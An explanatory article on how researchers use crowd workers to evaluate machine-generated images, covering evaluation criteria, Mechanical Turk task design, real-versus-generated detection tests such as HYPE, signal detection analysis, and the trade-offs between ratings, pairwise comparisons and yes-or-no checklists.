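# Crowdsourced evaluation of machine-generated images

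## What crowd workers are asked to judge, and why

In crowdsourced evaluation of machine-generated images, researchers measure how good an image generator is by showing its pictures to many people and asking them short questions. Most of these people are crowd workers, who sign up online, earn a small sum per task and have no special training in judging images. The questions concern whether a picture looks real, whether it is attractive, whether its parts fit together and whether it shows what the user asked for.

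For *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed generated pictures with real ones and asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell the two apart. Ten years later, developers still ask people to judge generated images. Anyone who judges images in a study is called a rater, whether they are a crowd worker, an unpaid volunteer, a trained annotator or an expert.

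### Image generators

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. The best-known early kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which dates from 2014 and consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Developers train the two together, so as the discriminator gets better at detecting generated pictures, the generator has to produce more realistic ones.

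Diffusion models later overtook GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. According to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), these models capture more variety than GANs, and a refinement called latent diffusion saves computing by working on a compressed version of the image. Many current generators are text-to-image models, which produce a picture to match a description the user types, called the prompt. Not all generators rely on diffusion alone. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models, including autoregressive ones, which build an image piece by piece and predict each piece from those before it, and hybrids of the autoregressive and diffusion designs.

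All of these are hard to grade. A program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats can be checked against correct labels, but countless different pictures would satisfy the prompt "a dog on a beach". In a pixel-by-pixel comparison with any one photograph, a good image would score badly if the dog were in a different place. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that GANs also lack an objective function by which to compare one model with another. A generator may fool its own discriminator only because that discriminator is weak. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) counted more than 24 quantitative measures and 5 qualitative ones, and found no consensus on which was best.

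### Four things "good" can mean

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) had at least five crowd workers judge each image, and the wording of its questions illustrates three of the four main criteria.

- **Fidelity**, also called realism, is how much the image looks like a real photograph. Their question was "Does the image look like a real photo or an AI-generated photo?"
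- **Aesthetic appeal** is how attractive the image is: "How aesthetically pleasing is the image?"
- **Alignment** is how well the image shows what its prompt asked for: "How well does the image match the description?"
- **Coherence** is whether the parts of the image fit together as one possible scene, in anatomy, object structure, perspective, light and physical relations. Lee and colleagues had no separate question for it. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow prompts more closely, has one, which asks whether elements such as anatomy, perspective and lighting form a "structurally consistent image".

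An image can look realistic but fail to match its prompt, and it can also contain anatomical errors. Suppose the prompt is "a violinist in a red coat playing on a rooftop at dawn, with a black cat asleep in the open violin case". The generator returns a close portrait of a violinist in soft window light. Her skin and hair look as if they were photographed with an expensive camera, but she is indoors, her coat is grey, there is no cat, and her bow hand has six fingers.

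Aesthetic appeal is high. Alignment is poor because the cat and the rooftop, about half of the prompt, are missing. Coherence is also poor because the violinist's hand has six fingers, and including the cat and the rooftop would not improve it. Fidelity depends on where the rater looks. The texture and light are photographic, but a rater who counts the fingers will conclude that the image is not a photograph. The prompt can also change what counts as a flaw. Liang and colleagues told their annotators to mark extra body parts as errors unless the prompt had asked for them.

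A single question about overall quality combines separate criteria into one score. In *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), raters ranked three images by weighing alignment, aesthetic quality and compositional coherence together. If an image of a violinist came second, the ranking would not show whether it lost because of a missing cat or an extra finger. In *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), annotators earning about $10 an hour compared two images on one criterion at a time, choosing one or declaring a tie. For alignment, they used a checklist of what the prompt required and were told to ignore style.

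Asking about each criterion separately matters because a generator can do well on one and badly on another. Lee and colleagues compared 26 models by win rate, the probability that a model beats another one picked at random. Openjourney, which its developers had tuned on artistic images, ranked near the top for aesthetics with a win rate of 0.84, but its win rate for looking like a real photograph was 0.08.

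Coherence is the least consistently defined of the four. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues use the term for logical consistency, which a chart titled "growth" lacks if it shows falling values. They class extra limbs as artifacts, meaning visible flaws left by the generator. Liang and colleagues have a category of "implausibility" that includes surplus body parts, warped furniture, garbled lettering and heavy blur. *EPIC* places anatomy under coherence and malformed objects under artifacts, but raters cast a single vote on visual quality that covers both. The violinist's finger is an artifact because it is a local flaw, but it also makes the hand less coherent. Two studies that report "coherence" may therefore have measured different things, and a reader needs the exact wording of the question before comparing their numbers.

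Generators have also struggled with this criterion the longest. The animals that Salimans and colleagues generated in 2016 had recognisable fur, eyes and noses, but in anatomically impossible combinations. In 2026, Li, Hu and colleagues judged in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that leading models had largely mastered basic prompt-following. Yet even the best of the 18 models they tested scored below 44 on anatomy, physical logic, animals and contact between objects, while the top overall score was about 65. These scores come from a model trained on the labels of 80 professional annotators, not from crowd workers, but they suggest that crowd studies of current generators most need good questions about these areas.

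### How a crowd task works

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Its basic arrangement is still the easiest way to understand crowd work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, the service began because Amazon's engineers could not write software to find duplicate product pages. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, instead devised a system that split the job into small pieces and sent them to people over the internet.

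On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a customer, called a requester, wrote a task, called a Human Intelligence Task or HIT, and set a reward for it. A worker accepted the task, followed the instructions and submitted an answer. Under the rules in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the requester then had 30 days to approve the answer and pay, or to reject it as wrong or careless. Requesters and workers never met, and the platform identified workers by number.

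In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues had four generators produce a picture for each of 1,000 captions from a standard collection of photographs. They added the original photographs for comparison, which brought the total to 5,000 images. Three different workers rated each image's fidelity and its alignment with the caption on five-point scales, for $0.05 a task. The 15,000 tasks took 148 workers 30 hours, and the rewards came to $750. At a median of 18 seconds per task, the pay worked out at about $10 an hour, well above the platform's median wage, which a 2017 paper cited by IEEE Spectrum put at roughly $2 an hour. Low piece rates reward speed, and workers who hurry are unlikely to check details such as the number of fingers on a hand.

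Researchers collect several answers per image because any one rater may make a mistake, misread the question or have unusual taste. They then combine the answers, which is called aggregation. Otani and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each image, then averaged those results across all of a model's images. Liang and colleagues also averaged their scores, but took a majority vote when raters marked which words of the prompt were depicted incorrectly.

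Aggregation cancels random error well, but it can also hide a correct observation. If three workers rate the violinist's fidelity at 5, 5 and 2, and the 2 comes from the only one who noticed the hand, the average is still a fairly high 4. If the question had been "Is there anything wrong with the anatomy?", the answers would have been no, no and yes, and a majority vote would have recorded a normal hand. Extra raters help only if enough of them look at the part of the image that contains the error.

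### Why not let a computer do it

Human judgments are expensive and slow to collect, so researchers have looked for formulas to replace them since the early GANs. Three of these formulas appear very often in the literature.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in the same paper as their Mechanical Turk test. The score relies on Inception, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. It is high when the network confidently assigns each generated image to one category and the images together cover many categories. The calculation uses neither the prompt nor any real photographs, and the network can still confidently classify a dog with five legs as a dog. Salimans and colleagues also warned that a generator trained directly to raise the score would produce images that exploit the network's weaknesses.

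The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares generated images with real photographs. The researcher runs a set of each through the Inception network and records the visual features it computes. FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and variation of those features, so lower is better. It is meaningful only for sets, so researchers can't use it to score the violinist image alone, and it doesn't show that hands are the problem.

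CLIPScore measures alignment. It uses CLIP, a network that learned from pictures paired with text to give matching pictures and sentences similar numerical descriptions. The closer the description of a generated image is to that of its prompt, the higher the score. Unlike FID, it works on single images, but it doesn't measure beauty and was never meant to check anatomy. It also seems unable to register further improvement, since Otani and colleagues found that the best generators they tested already scored level with real photographs.

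None of the three directly measures what a person sees, and several studies have found that they conflict with human ratings. So researchers kept asking people to judge images, both to compare generators and to check whether the formulas could be trusted. But human raters can miss a lack of variety, as Borji describes. A generator that had memorised a handful of its training photographs could fool every rater who saw one picture at a time. The Inception Score and FID do take variety into account, which is one reason to report them alongside human ratings.

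### Reliability and validity

The value of a crowd study depends on its reliability and validity. A study is reliable if repeating it with new workers of the same kind would give the same answer. It is valid if it measures what the researchers say it measures, such as fidelity or coherence.

A study can be reliable without being valid. Suppose portrait generator A makes gorgeous pictures, many with malformed hands, while generator B makes drab ones with correct anatomy. To find out which is more coherent, a researcher shows 100 workers a picture from each and asks "Which image is better?" Of these workers, 78 choose A. A month later, another 100 workers see the same pair, and 77 choose A. The result is stable, but it would be false to report that A is more coherent, because the workers were responding to light and colour. Adding a thousand workers would make the figure more precise but wouldn't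 correct this error. If the question were "Which image has more mistakes in the hands?", the answers might well favour B.

In 2016, Salimans and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers an equal mix of real and generated pictures, all of them tiny, and the workers sorted 78.7% correctly. The researchers themselves got more than 95% right. They suspected that the workers did not know this kind of picture well enough or did not care enough. Results also changed "drastically" once workers received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned where the flaws were. A second group of untrained workers might have scored near 78.7% again, but the score depended partly on the workers, so anyone who treated it purely as a measure of the images would have overrated the generator.

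Reliability is easier to check than validity, because researchers can compare raters with one another or repeat the study. Checking validity requires an outside standard, such as images whose flaws an expert has already counted. For years, published work was weak on both. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, of which 20 used human raters. None of the 20 reported how much its raters agreed, and they rarely discussed whether their method of collecting ratings was valid.

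## Testing whether people can tell generated images from real ones

The oldest crowd test of an image generator measures fidelity by showing raters a mixture of real and generated images and asking which are which. Each answer is right or wrong, and the more mistakes raters make, the more realistic the generated images must be. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, preferred this test to asking "Is the image photorealistic?" because that question only collects opinions, and raters may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

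### The basic design

The researcher collects real images of the same kind as the generated ones, often from the generator's training data. Images in both sets must have the same size and cropping, or raters could tell them apart by format alone. The researcher then shuffles the two sets together, usually in equal numbers, and shows the images one at a time. Each image either disappears after a fixed time, such as one second, or stays until the rater answers "real" or "generated".

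The result is the deception rate, the share of images whose origin the raters get wrong. Suppose a rater sees 50 real and 50 generated images, and mistakes 20 of the generated ones for real and 10 of the real ones for generated. That makes 30 mistakes in 100 images, so the deception rate is 30%. Random guessing would give about 50%. Many papers count only the mistakes on generated images, which here would be 20 out of 50, or 40%. Papers describe both figures as how often a generator "fools" people, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

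Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) ran an early version of this test in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, with 15 volunteers instead of crowd workers. Each image came from one of four sources: two versions of their new model (LAPGAN), an older GAN, or CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide. The image stayed on the screen for one of 11 durations between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds before a grey mask replaced it. Across about 10,000 answers, the volunteers judged around 40% of the better LAPGAN version's images to be real, compared with 10% or less for the older GAN.

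They also recognised more than 90% of the real photographs as real. A perfect generator's images would have been judged real just as often, so the 40% score was further from success than it would have been if the target were 50%.

### What feedback does to the score

The following year Salimans and colleagues moved the test to Mechanical Turk. Workers identified their generated handwritten digits correctly in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the votes were independent, guessing would give a result within about 2.2 points of 50% in 95% of such tests, so the workers may have been able to tell the difference, but only very slightly. On CIFAR-10 the workers were 78.7% accurate, a deception rate of 21.3%. When the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the best Inception Scores, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so selecting images raised the deception rate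 by seven points with no change to the generator.

Workers made fewer errors after getting feedback on their mistakes, so studies that gave feedback are hard to compare with studies that didn't. If one developer reports a 30% error rate from workers who never saw a correct answer, and another reports 25% from workers who had practised with feedback, the second developer's generator may well be better.

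The two CIFAR-10 results, 40% in 2015 and 21.3% in 2016, can't be compared, so the drop doesn't show that generators got worse. Denton and colleagues counted only mistakes about generated images and showed each image for at most two seconds. Salimans and colleagues also counted mistakes about real images.

People can get better at telling generated images from real ones with examples or training. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), after seeing a few examples, two groups of participants improved by about 13% and 11% on images that had been transmitted online. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training made analysts better at telling the two apart in a set of 47 photographs and 50 generated images.

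### Showing the real image next to the fake

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, tested a program that adds colour to grey photographs. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk the original colour photograph and the program's version as a pair, and asked them to click on the one with fake colours.

1. Each image, 256 pixels square, appeared for one second. The worker then had unlimited time to answer.
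2. The first 10 pairs were practice, with feedback, and did not count.
3. The next 40 pairs counted, and the worker got no feedback on them.
4. Each worker did one session on one program, and 40 workers judged each program.
5. In a tenth of the trials the fake had colours copied from a random other photograph. Workers caught 87% of these, which suggests that they understood the task and were paying attention.

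The program fooled workers in 32% of trials, compared with 18% for an earlier method. The target here is 50%, because a program that reproduced the original colours exactly would give workers two identical pictures, and they could only guess. The program did better than 50% on some photographs, often because the original had an odd colour cast and the program's version had more typical colours.

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) reused the protocol with about 50 workers per program and no check trials. Its program turned maps into aerial photographs that fooled workers 18.9% of the time. The maps it made from aerial photographs fooled them only 6.1% of the time, perhaps because small errors stand out more among straight lines. In these tests, the real and fake images in each pair showed different places. Showing the same place in both would have made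 the task so easy that every program might have scored near zero.

The same paper retested the colorization program of Zhang and colleagues and got 27.8%, compared with 32.3% in the original study. Each figure has a margin of two to three points, so chance could explain the difference. But the difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best two programs in the original study, so a developer who copies a rival program's score from an old paper instead of retesting the program can easily get the ranking wrong. Zhang and colleagues had posted all their sessions at the same time and assigned workers to programs at random, so that similar groups of workers judged every program.

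Other papers soon adopted variants of this protocol. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) kept the 10 practice pairs and 40 scored pairs but asked workers to click on the real image. *GANalyze* (2019) used series of 100 pairs, including 20 with deliberately poor fakes as checks, and gave new workers 20 practice pairs first.

### HYPE, a standardised test

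By 2019 almost every laboratory had its own version of the test. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) designed *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation) as a standard test that any developer could rerun. They returned to single images and built a timed and an untimed version.

The timed version measures the shortest viewing time at which a rater can still tell real images from generated ones. After a countdown, an image appears, at first for 500 milliseconds. Four scrambled images then flash for 30 milliseconds each, to stop the rater from examining the afterimage. The rater answers and learns whether the answer was right. A correct answer shortens the next viewing time and a mistake lengthens it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Psychologists call this an adaptive staircase, because the viewing time steps down and up until it settles around the rater's limit.

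Zhou and colleagues aimed to find the viewing time at which a rater is right 75% of the time. A staircase settles there if it shortens the viewing time by 10 milliseconds after each correct answer and lengthens it by 30 after each mistake. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the two adjustments balance when 10p = 30(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. The paper gives the two step sizes in reverse, but it probably swaps them by mistake, because those steps would balance at 25%, well below guessing. Every rater completed three staircases of 150 images. The score is the average of the most frequent viewing time in each of the three staircases, and a higher score means a better generator.

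The timed version took an hour per rater and cost about $360 per generator. The untimed version took ten minutes and cost about $60. Each rater saw 50 real and 50 generated images for as long as they liked, and the score was the deception rate. The instructions disclosed the even split because workers compared notes on online forums, where some would have learned it and then answered differently from those who hadn't.

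To take part, a worker had to pass a test with another 100 images, half of them generated by several different GANs, by correctly identifying at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the generated ones. Zhou and colleagues estimated the chance of passing by guessing at about one in a thousand. They used 30 new raters for every run, 930 in all. Because the test excludes people who are bad at spotting fakes, HYPE scores should be lower than they would be if the general public rated the images.

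On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces shrunk to 64 pixels square, the untimed scores for four GANs were 50.7% for StyleGAN, 40.3% for ProGAN, 10.0% for BEGAN and 3.8% for WGAN-GP. In the timed version, StyleGAN came first with 439 milliseconds and ProGAN second with 364, but the last two tied because raters spotted both at the minimum of 100 milliseconds. The untimed test, which was cheaper, was therefore more informative for weak generators. Across the face generators, the scores had practically no correlation with FID.

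StyleGAN scored 50.7% on faces 64 pixels wide but only 27.6% on FFHQ, a set of faces 1,024 pixels square. A 64-pixel face is too small to show badly drawn eyelashes or earrings, and real photographs also look poor at that size. Scores were lower still for other subjects. BigGAN, another GAN, scored around 20% on lemons and about 2% on baseball players. A claim that people "cannot tell the difference" is hard to interpret without knowing the size and subject of the images.

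### When raters lean towards "real"

The 50.7% averages two quite different error rates. Raters took 62.2% of StyleGAN's small faces for real and 39.3% of the real faces for generated. They called 60.7% of the real faces real, almost the same share as for the generated faces, so they leaned towards "real" for both. Quoted alone, the 62.2% is misleading because it is above chance and suggests that the generated faces were perhaps more convincing than photographs.

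Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks of this kind, measures a rater's ability to see a difference separately from any tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that every image gives the rater some impression of fakeness. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve for each type of image, with a higher average for generated images than for real ones. The rater answers "generated" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero when the rater sees no difference. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero for a rater who favours neither answer and positive for one who leans towards "real".

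Both come from two percentages. H is the share of generated images that raters correctly call generated, and F is the share of real images that they wrongly call generated. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For StyleGAN on the small faces, H is 100 − 62.2 = 37.8% and F is 39.3%, which correspond to positions of −0.31 and −0.27. This gives d′ = −0.31 + 0.27 = −0.04, which is practically zero, and c = ½ × (0.31 + 0.27) = +0.29. Raters in this test could not tell StyleGAN's faces from the photographs and had a moderate lean towards answering "real", so the 62.2% is not evidence that StyleGAN surpassed the photographs.

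At zero sensitivity, the lean does not affect the overall deception rate, which stays at 50% in an even mixture of real and generated images. It does affect the rate once raters can see a difference. For example, suppose two groups of raters both have a d′ of 1. The first group has no lean and takes 31% of the generated images for real. The second leans strongly towards "real", with a c of 1, and takes 69% of them for real. Its overall deception rate is 38%, against 31% for the first group. A developer who tested with the second group would therefore report a more realistic generator, even though the images were the same.

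A bias toward answering "real" can also make people look worse than guessing. In *DF26* (2026), a study of generated video, viewers correctly identified only 25.2% of the clips from one generator as fake. They also called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they would be expected to label about 24% of fakes correctly even if those fakes had no visible flaws. The d′ for that generator is about 0.04, which means viewers could barely distinguish its clips from genuine ones, and their bias explains why they scored below chance.

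Asking workers to pick the real image from a pair avoids most of the bias towards answering "real", because a worker who trusts every picture still has to choose one. Error rates for pairs and single images are not interchangeable, though. In signal detection theory, an unbiased rater with a d′ of 1 misjudges 31% of single images but only 24% of pairs, because two images carry more information than one.

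### Detection studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies are far larger, and most recruit visitors to a public website instead of paid workers. They also aim to find out how easily generated images fool people, whereas earlier studies aimed to grade a generator. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to each study's published percentages, with HYPE and the 2023 study *Seeing is not always believing* included for comparison.

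| Study | Images | Generated images identified | Real images identified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN faces, 64 pixels | 37.8% | 60.7% | −0.04 | +0.29 |
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN faces, 1,024 pixels | 71.6% | 73.2% | 1.19 | +0.02 |
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Mixed photographs | 55.8% | 66.9% | 0.58 | +0.15 |
| Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* | Mixed photographs | 63% | about 60% | about 0.6 | about 0 |
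| Kamali and colleagues | Photographs of people | 76% | 74% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.09 | +0.02 |

These values are rough because they combine results from many people and many images. They still vary very widely, with no consistent trend over time, and people did best in one of the newest studies. The results differ mostly because the researchers chose different images and tested different people.

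Roca and colleagues, at Microsoft, analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players of an online quiz during one week of August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than flipping a coin. But about two thirds of the images were generated, so a player who answered "generated" every time would have scored around 67%. An even mixture of real and generated images, or separate figures for each, makes such scores much easier to interpret. The three most misjudged images were real photographs. Only 12.6% of players recognised the most misjudged one as real. It showed American troops in Afghanistan, with unusual light and helicopter blades frozen in mid-turn. Players seem to have been comparing each image with their idea of what AI pictures look like.

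Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people, and their study is the most useful of the group because they deliberately varied the conditions. People identified 72% of generated images when they had one second to look, 77% with five seconds, and 82% with twenty. Their accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after five seconds, presumably because there were no flaws to find. People called 63% of the first images they saw fake, but this suspicion faded after they had seen a few more. A study that shows each person only two or three images would therefore measure this initial suspicion as well as the ability to tell generated images from real ones.

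The team also tested how its selection of images affected the results. It had generated more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 most convincing. Later it reran the prompts for 39 of these and used all 482 resulting images. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unpicked ones. The main results also exclude 68 generated and 4 real images that more than 90% of people identified correctly. The 76% in the table therefore applies to selected images, and people would detect a larger share of these generators' usual output.

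The selection of images probably also explains the lowest recent score. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on 120 images chosen to be difficult, with carefully picked output from the generator Midjourney. Participants were right only 54% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults judge portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and 85.2% of the answers were correct. Each participant had four practice images with feedback. Many said they relied on texture or a painting-like look, and among those using phones, the ones who did scored somewhat higher. Pavão's title is too sweeping given this result, although 85% on one set of portraits doesn't show that people can spot fakes in general.

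Results depend on the raters as well as the pictures. In the portrait study, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties, and people on computers were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than people on phones. A developer could therefore make a generator look considerably more realistic by recruiting older raters who use phones. Kim and colleagues later gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, caught every generated portrait and had a d′ of 3.41, against about 2.3 for people in their twenties. But it was biased toward answering "generated" and mislabeled 22.7% of the real photographs, so its overall accuracy of 88.6% was about the same as theirs.

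All these figures go out of date quickly. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites research on everyday scenes in which detection dropped substantially for images from more advanced generators. The images in the large studies above date from 2025 at the latest.

### Near chance, and beyond photographs

Once raters are close to 50%, the test can measure little further improvement. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three points in its training, and the score rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then to 50.3%. More training might have improved the faces further, but the score would have stayed near 50%. Two generators that both reach 50% are rated equal, even if one makes dull portraits and the other beautiful ones, or if one ignores half of the prompt. The image of the violinist, which lacks the cat and the rooftop, could pass as a photograph if her hand were out of the frame.

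A score reliably above 50% wouldn't help to rank them either, because it doesn't show greater fidelity. Zhou and colleagues call this hyperrealism, but when half the images are real, it means that raters can see a difference and tend to label the images the wrong way round. The generated images then match people's idea of a photograph better than actual photographs do, like the colorized pictures that beat originals with a colour cast.

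A score near 50% can also come from poor viewing conditions. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, people did worse than chance on 43% of the generated images when they had one second to look, but on only 17% with unlimited time. Small pictures, tired workers and phone screens have a similar effect. The check trials of Zhang and colleagues are valuable because they make inattention a much less likely explanation when workers catch 87% of obvious fakes and still fail on the generator's images.

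Asking raters whether an image is real or generated makes no sense for many of the images that people now request, because the question presupposes that a real version could exist. If the prompt asks for a violinist playing on the rings of Saturn, every rater will answer "generated" because of the subject, so a flawless image will score as badly as a clumsy one. Less extreme scenes have a milder version of this problem. Kamali and colleagues list a selfie with a bear among the signs of a generated image, but if the user asked for a selfie with a bear, the image should include one.

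Drawings and paintings have no photographic original, so researchers can't ask whether they are real photographs. According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), most studies of AI art instead ask participants whether a person or an AI made the picture. That question has a right answer, but it measures how closely the work resembles human art. An illustration may be recognisable as AI work from its style alone and still be exactly what the user wanted.

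*Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks* (2017) used an early alternative that left out the real image. On some trials, workers saw two generated images of the same street scene or room, made by different programs from the same layout, and picked the more realistic one. This can show which program's images look more realistic even when both sets could pass as real on their own. But without a real image as a fixed reference, a program can win every comparison even if its images don't look real.

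## Choosing between ratings, comparisons and yes-or-no questions

How attractive an image is and how well it matches its prompt are matters of opinion, so researchers have to decide how raters will express theirs. Raters can score one image, pick the better of two, put several in order or answer yes-or-no questions. Otani and colleagues surveyed 20 text-to-image papers that used human raters. Ten had raters choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a numerical scale, with some papers using more than one method. The choice of method can change which generator ranks first, even with the same images.

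### Rating one image at a time

In a rating task, the rater sees one image, usually with its prompt, and scores it on a Likert scale, a set of ordered options that commonly runs from 1 to 5. The researcher then averages the scores. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, Stable Diffusion, the best of the four generators, averaged 3.09 for fidelity, while real photographs averaged 4.49. A reader can see at once that it fell well short of a photograph. A researcher who adds a fifth generator later needs ratings only for the new images.

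Two raters may have the same opinion of an image and still give it different ratings. Before their main study, Otani and colleagues ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk to find out how much the wording matters. They used 200 image-caption pairs based on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Half had the real photograph, and half had an image that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption. Workers earned $0.04 a task, and each could do at most 40 tasks so that a few fast workers couldn't supply most of the answers.

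The first version of the task had a general question about quality and the usual generic labels. In the second, raters judged fidelity by whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and the alignment labels described more exactly how much of the caption the image matched. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the concrete wording, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

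The fidelity result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the question also changed from quality to realism. The alignment result is a better test of the labels, and workers agreed much more there too. But 0.26 is still low, and wording has a limited effect on agreement when the material is hard to judge. In the main study, alpha for alignment was 0.48 on COCO captions but 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings.

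Otani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of labelling only the ends of the scale, such as "worst" and "best", because raters then have to decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 mean. A researcher measuring alignment could label the five points "nothing in the prompt", "a small part", "about half", "most" and "everything".

Even with good labels, the meaning of a score can drift between studies. Stable Diffusion averaged 2.83 for fidelity in the pilot with the concrete wording and 3.09 in the main study, which had more captions and a different filter for workers. If its developers had changed the generator between the two studies, they might have mistaken the 0.26 increase for progress. Including real photographs in every study is an inexpensive way to check for drift, although it would have revealed little here, because the photographs scored almost the same both times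 (4.43 and 4.49).

### Choosing between images

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two images made from the same input and picks the better one on a stated criterion. The result is a win rate. In *Enforcing perceptual consistency on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2019) tested a new way of training a program that turns maps and outline drawings into realistic pictures. They asked Mechanical Turk workers "Which image looks more natural?" and collected five decisions on each of 100 images for three kinds of scene. The new version beat the old one in 56.16% of decisions on street scenes, 52.37% on aerial views and 50.04% on building fronts.

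If the 500 decisions for each kind of scene were independent, guessing would give a result within about 4.4 points of 50% in 95% of such studies. The preference is reasonably clear only for the street scenes. Because the comparisons didn't include a real image, the three percentages don't measure whether either version's pictures looked natural.

Comparisons are popular because raters don't have to decide for themselves what a "4" means. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, even though they prefer to judge images one at a time. Every rater might give two portraits a 4, yet most might prefer the same one when they see the two together, so comparisons are attractive when generators are close in quality.

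Otani and colleagues accept that comparisons are usually easier and more consistent, but they chose ratings for three reasons. Comparisons require every research team to use the same baseline generators, which soon become outdated. An image may win because it is good or because the other image is bad. Comparison results from different years also can't be placed on a common scale. Rating scores drift too, which weakens the last argument, but a rating at least gives some information about an image's quality without reference to another image.

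Another problem with comparisons is the number of votes they need. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to pair n generators, so 5 generators make 10 pairings and 26 make 325. With 100 prompts and five votes on each pair of images, comparing 26 generators would take 162,500 votes, while rating every image five times would take only 13,000 ratings. Researchers can reduce the number of votes by collecting them on a sample of pairs and estimating a score for each generator, such as an Elo score.

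Researchers who use comparisons also have to decide whether to allow ties. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer image A and 60 see no difference. Without a tie option, the 60 will split roughly evenly and A will win by about 70 to 30, as if 30 people had preferred B. With a tie option, the result is 40 votes for A, none for B and 60 ties, which reflects the raters' opinions much more accurately. However, some raters may choose "tie" to avoid looking closely.

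Ranking extends the comparison to three or more images. It is efficient because a rater who puts four images in order supplies the results of six pairings in one task. But the six results come from one person judging one set of images, so they carry less information than six independent votes. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one image is than the next. Three images are ranked 1, 2 and 3 even if the first two are almost equal in quality and the third is terrible.

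### Yes-or-no questions and checklists

The simplest format is a single yes-or-no question. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) recruited 249 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and asked them, "Does the image align with the prompt?" Three people judged each of 8,295 images, and the majority answer counted. All three agreed on 80.3% of the images. A generator's score is the share of its images judged to match their prompts, which is easy to understand.

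These scores also seem to carry over from one study to another. Guimarães and Perona copied their instructions from *GenEval 2* (2025), which had tested two of the same generators. They found that 53.1% of Stable Diffusion XL's images matched their prompts, compared with 56.6% in the earlier study. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 78.7% and 77.0%. The prompts were simple ones about objects, numbers, colours and positions, so results might agree less closely for prompts that leave more to interpretation.

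A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show how closely an image matches its prompt. If the image showed the violinist in a red coat on a rooftop but left out the cat, a strict rater would answer "no", just as for a picture of an empty car park. A lenient rater might overlook the missing cat and answer "yes". The question doesn't specify how much an image can get wrong and still count as a match.

A checklist restores some of the lost detail by splitting the judgement into many small questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, used checklists to test generators that combine several reference pictures according to an instruction. An AI model wrote the questions under a set of rules:

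- Each question covers one criterion.
- A rater can settle it by looking at the images.
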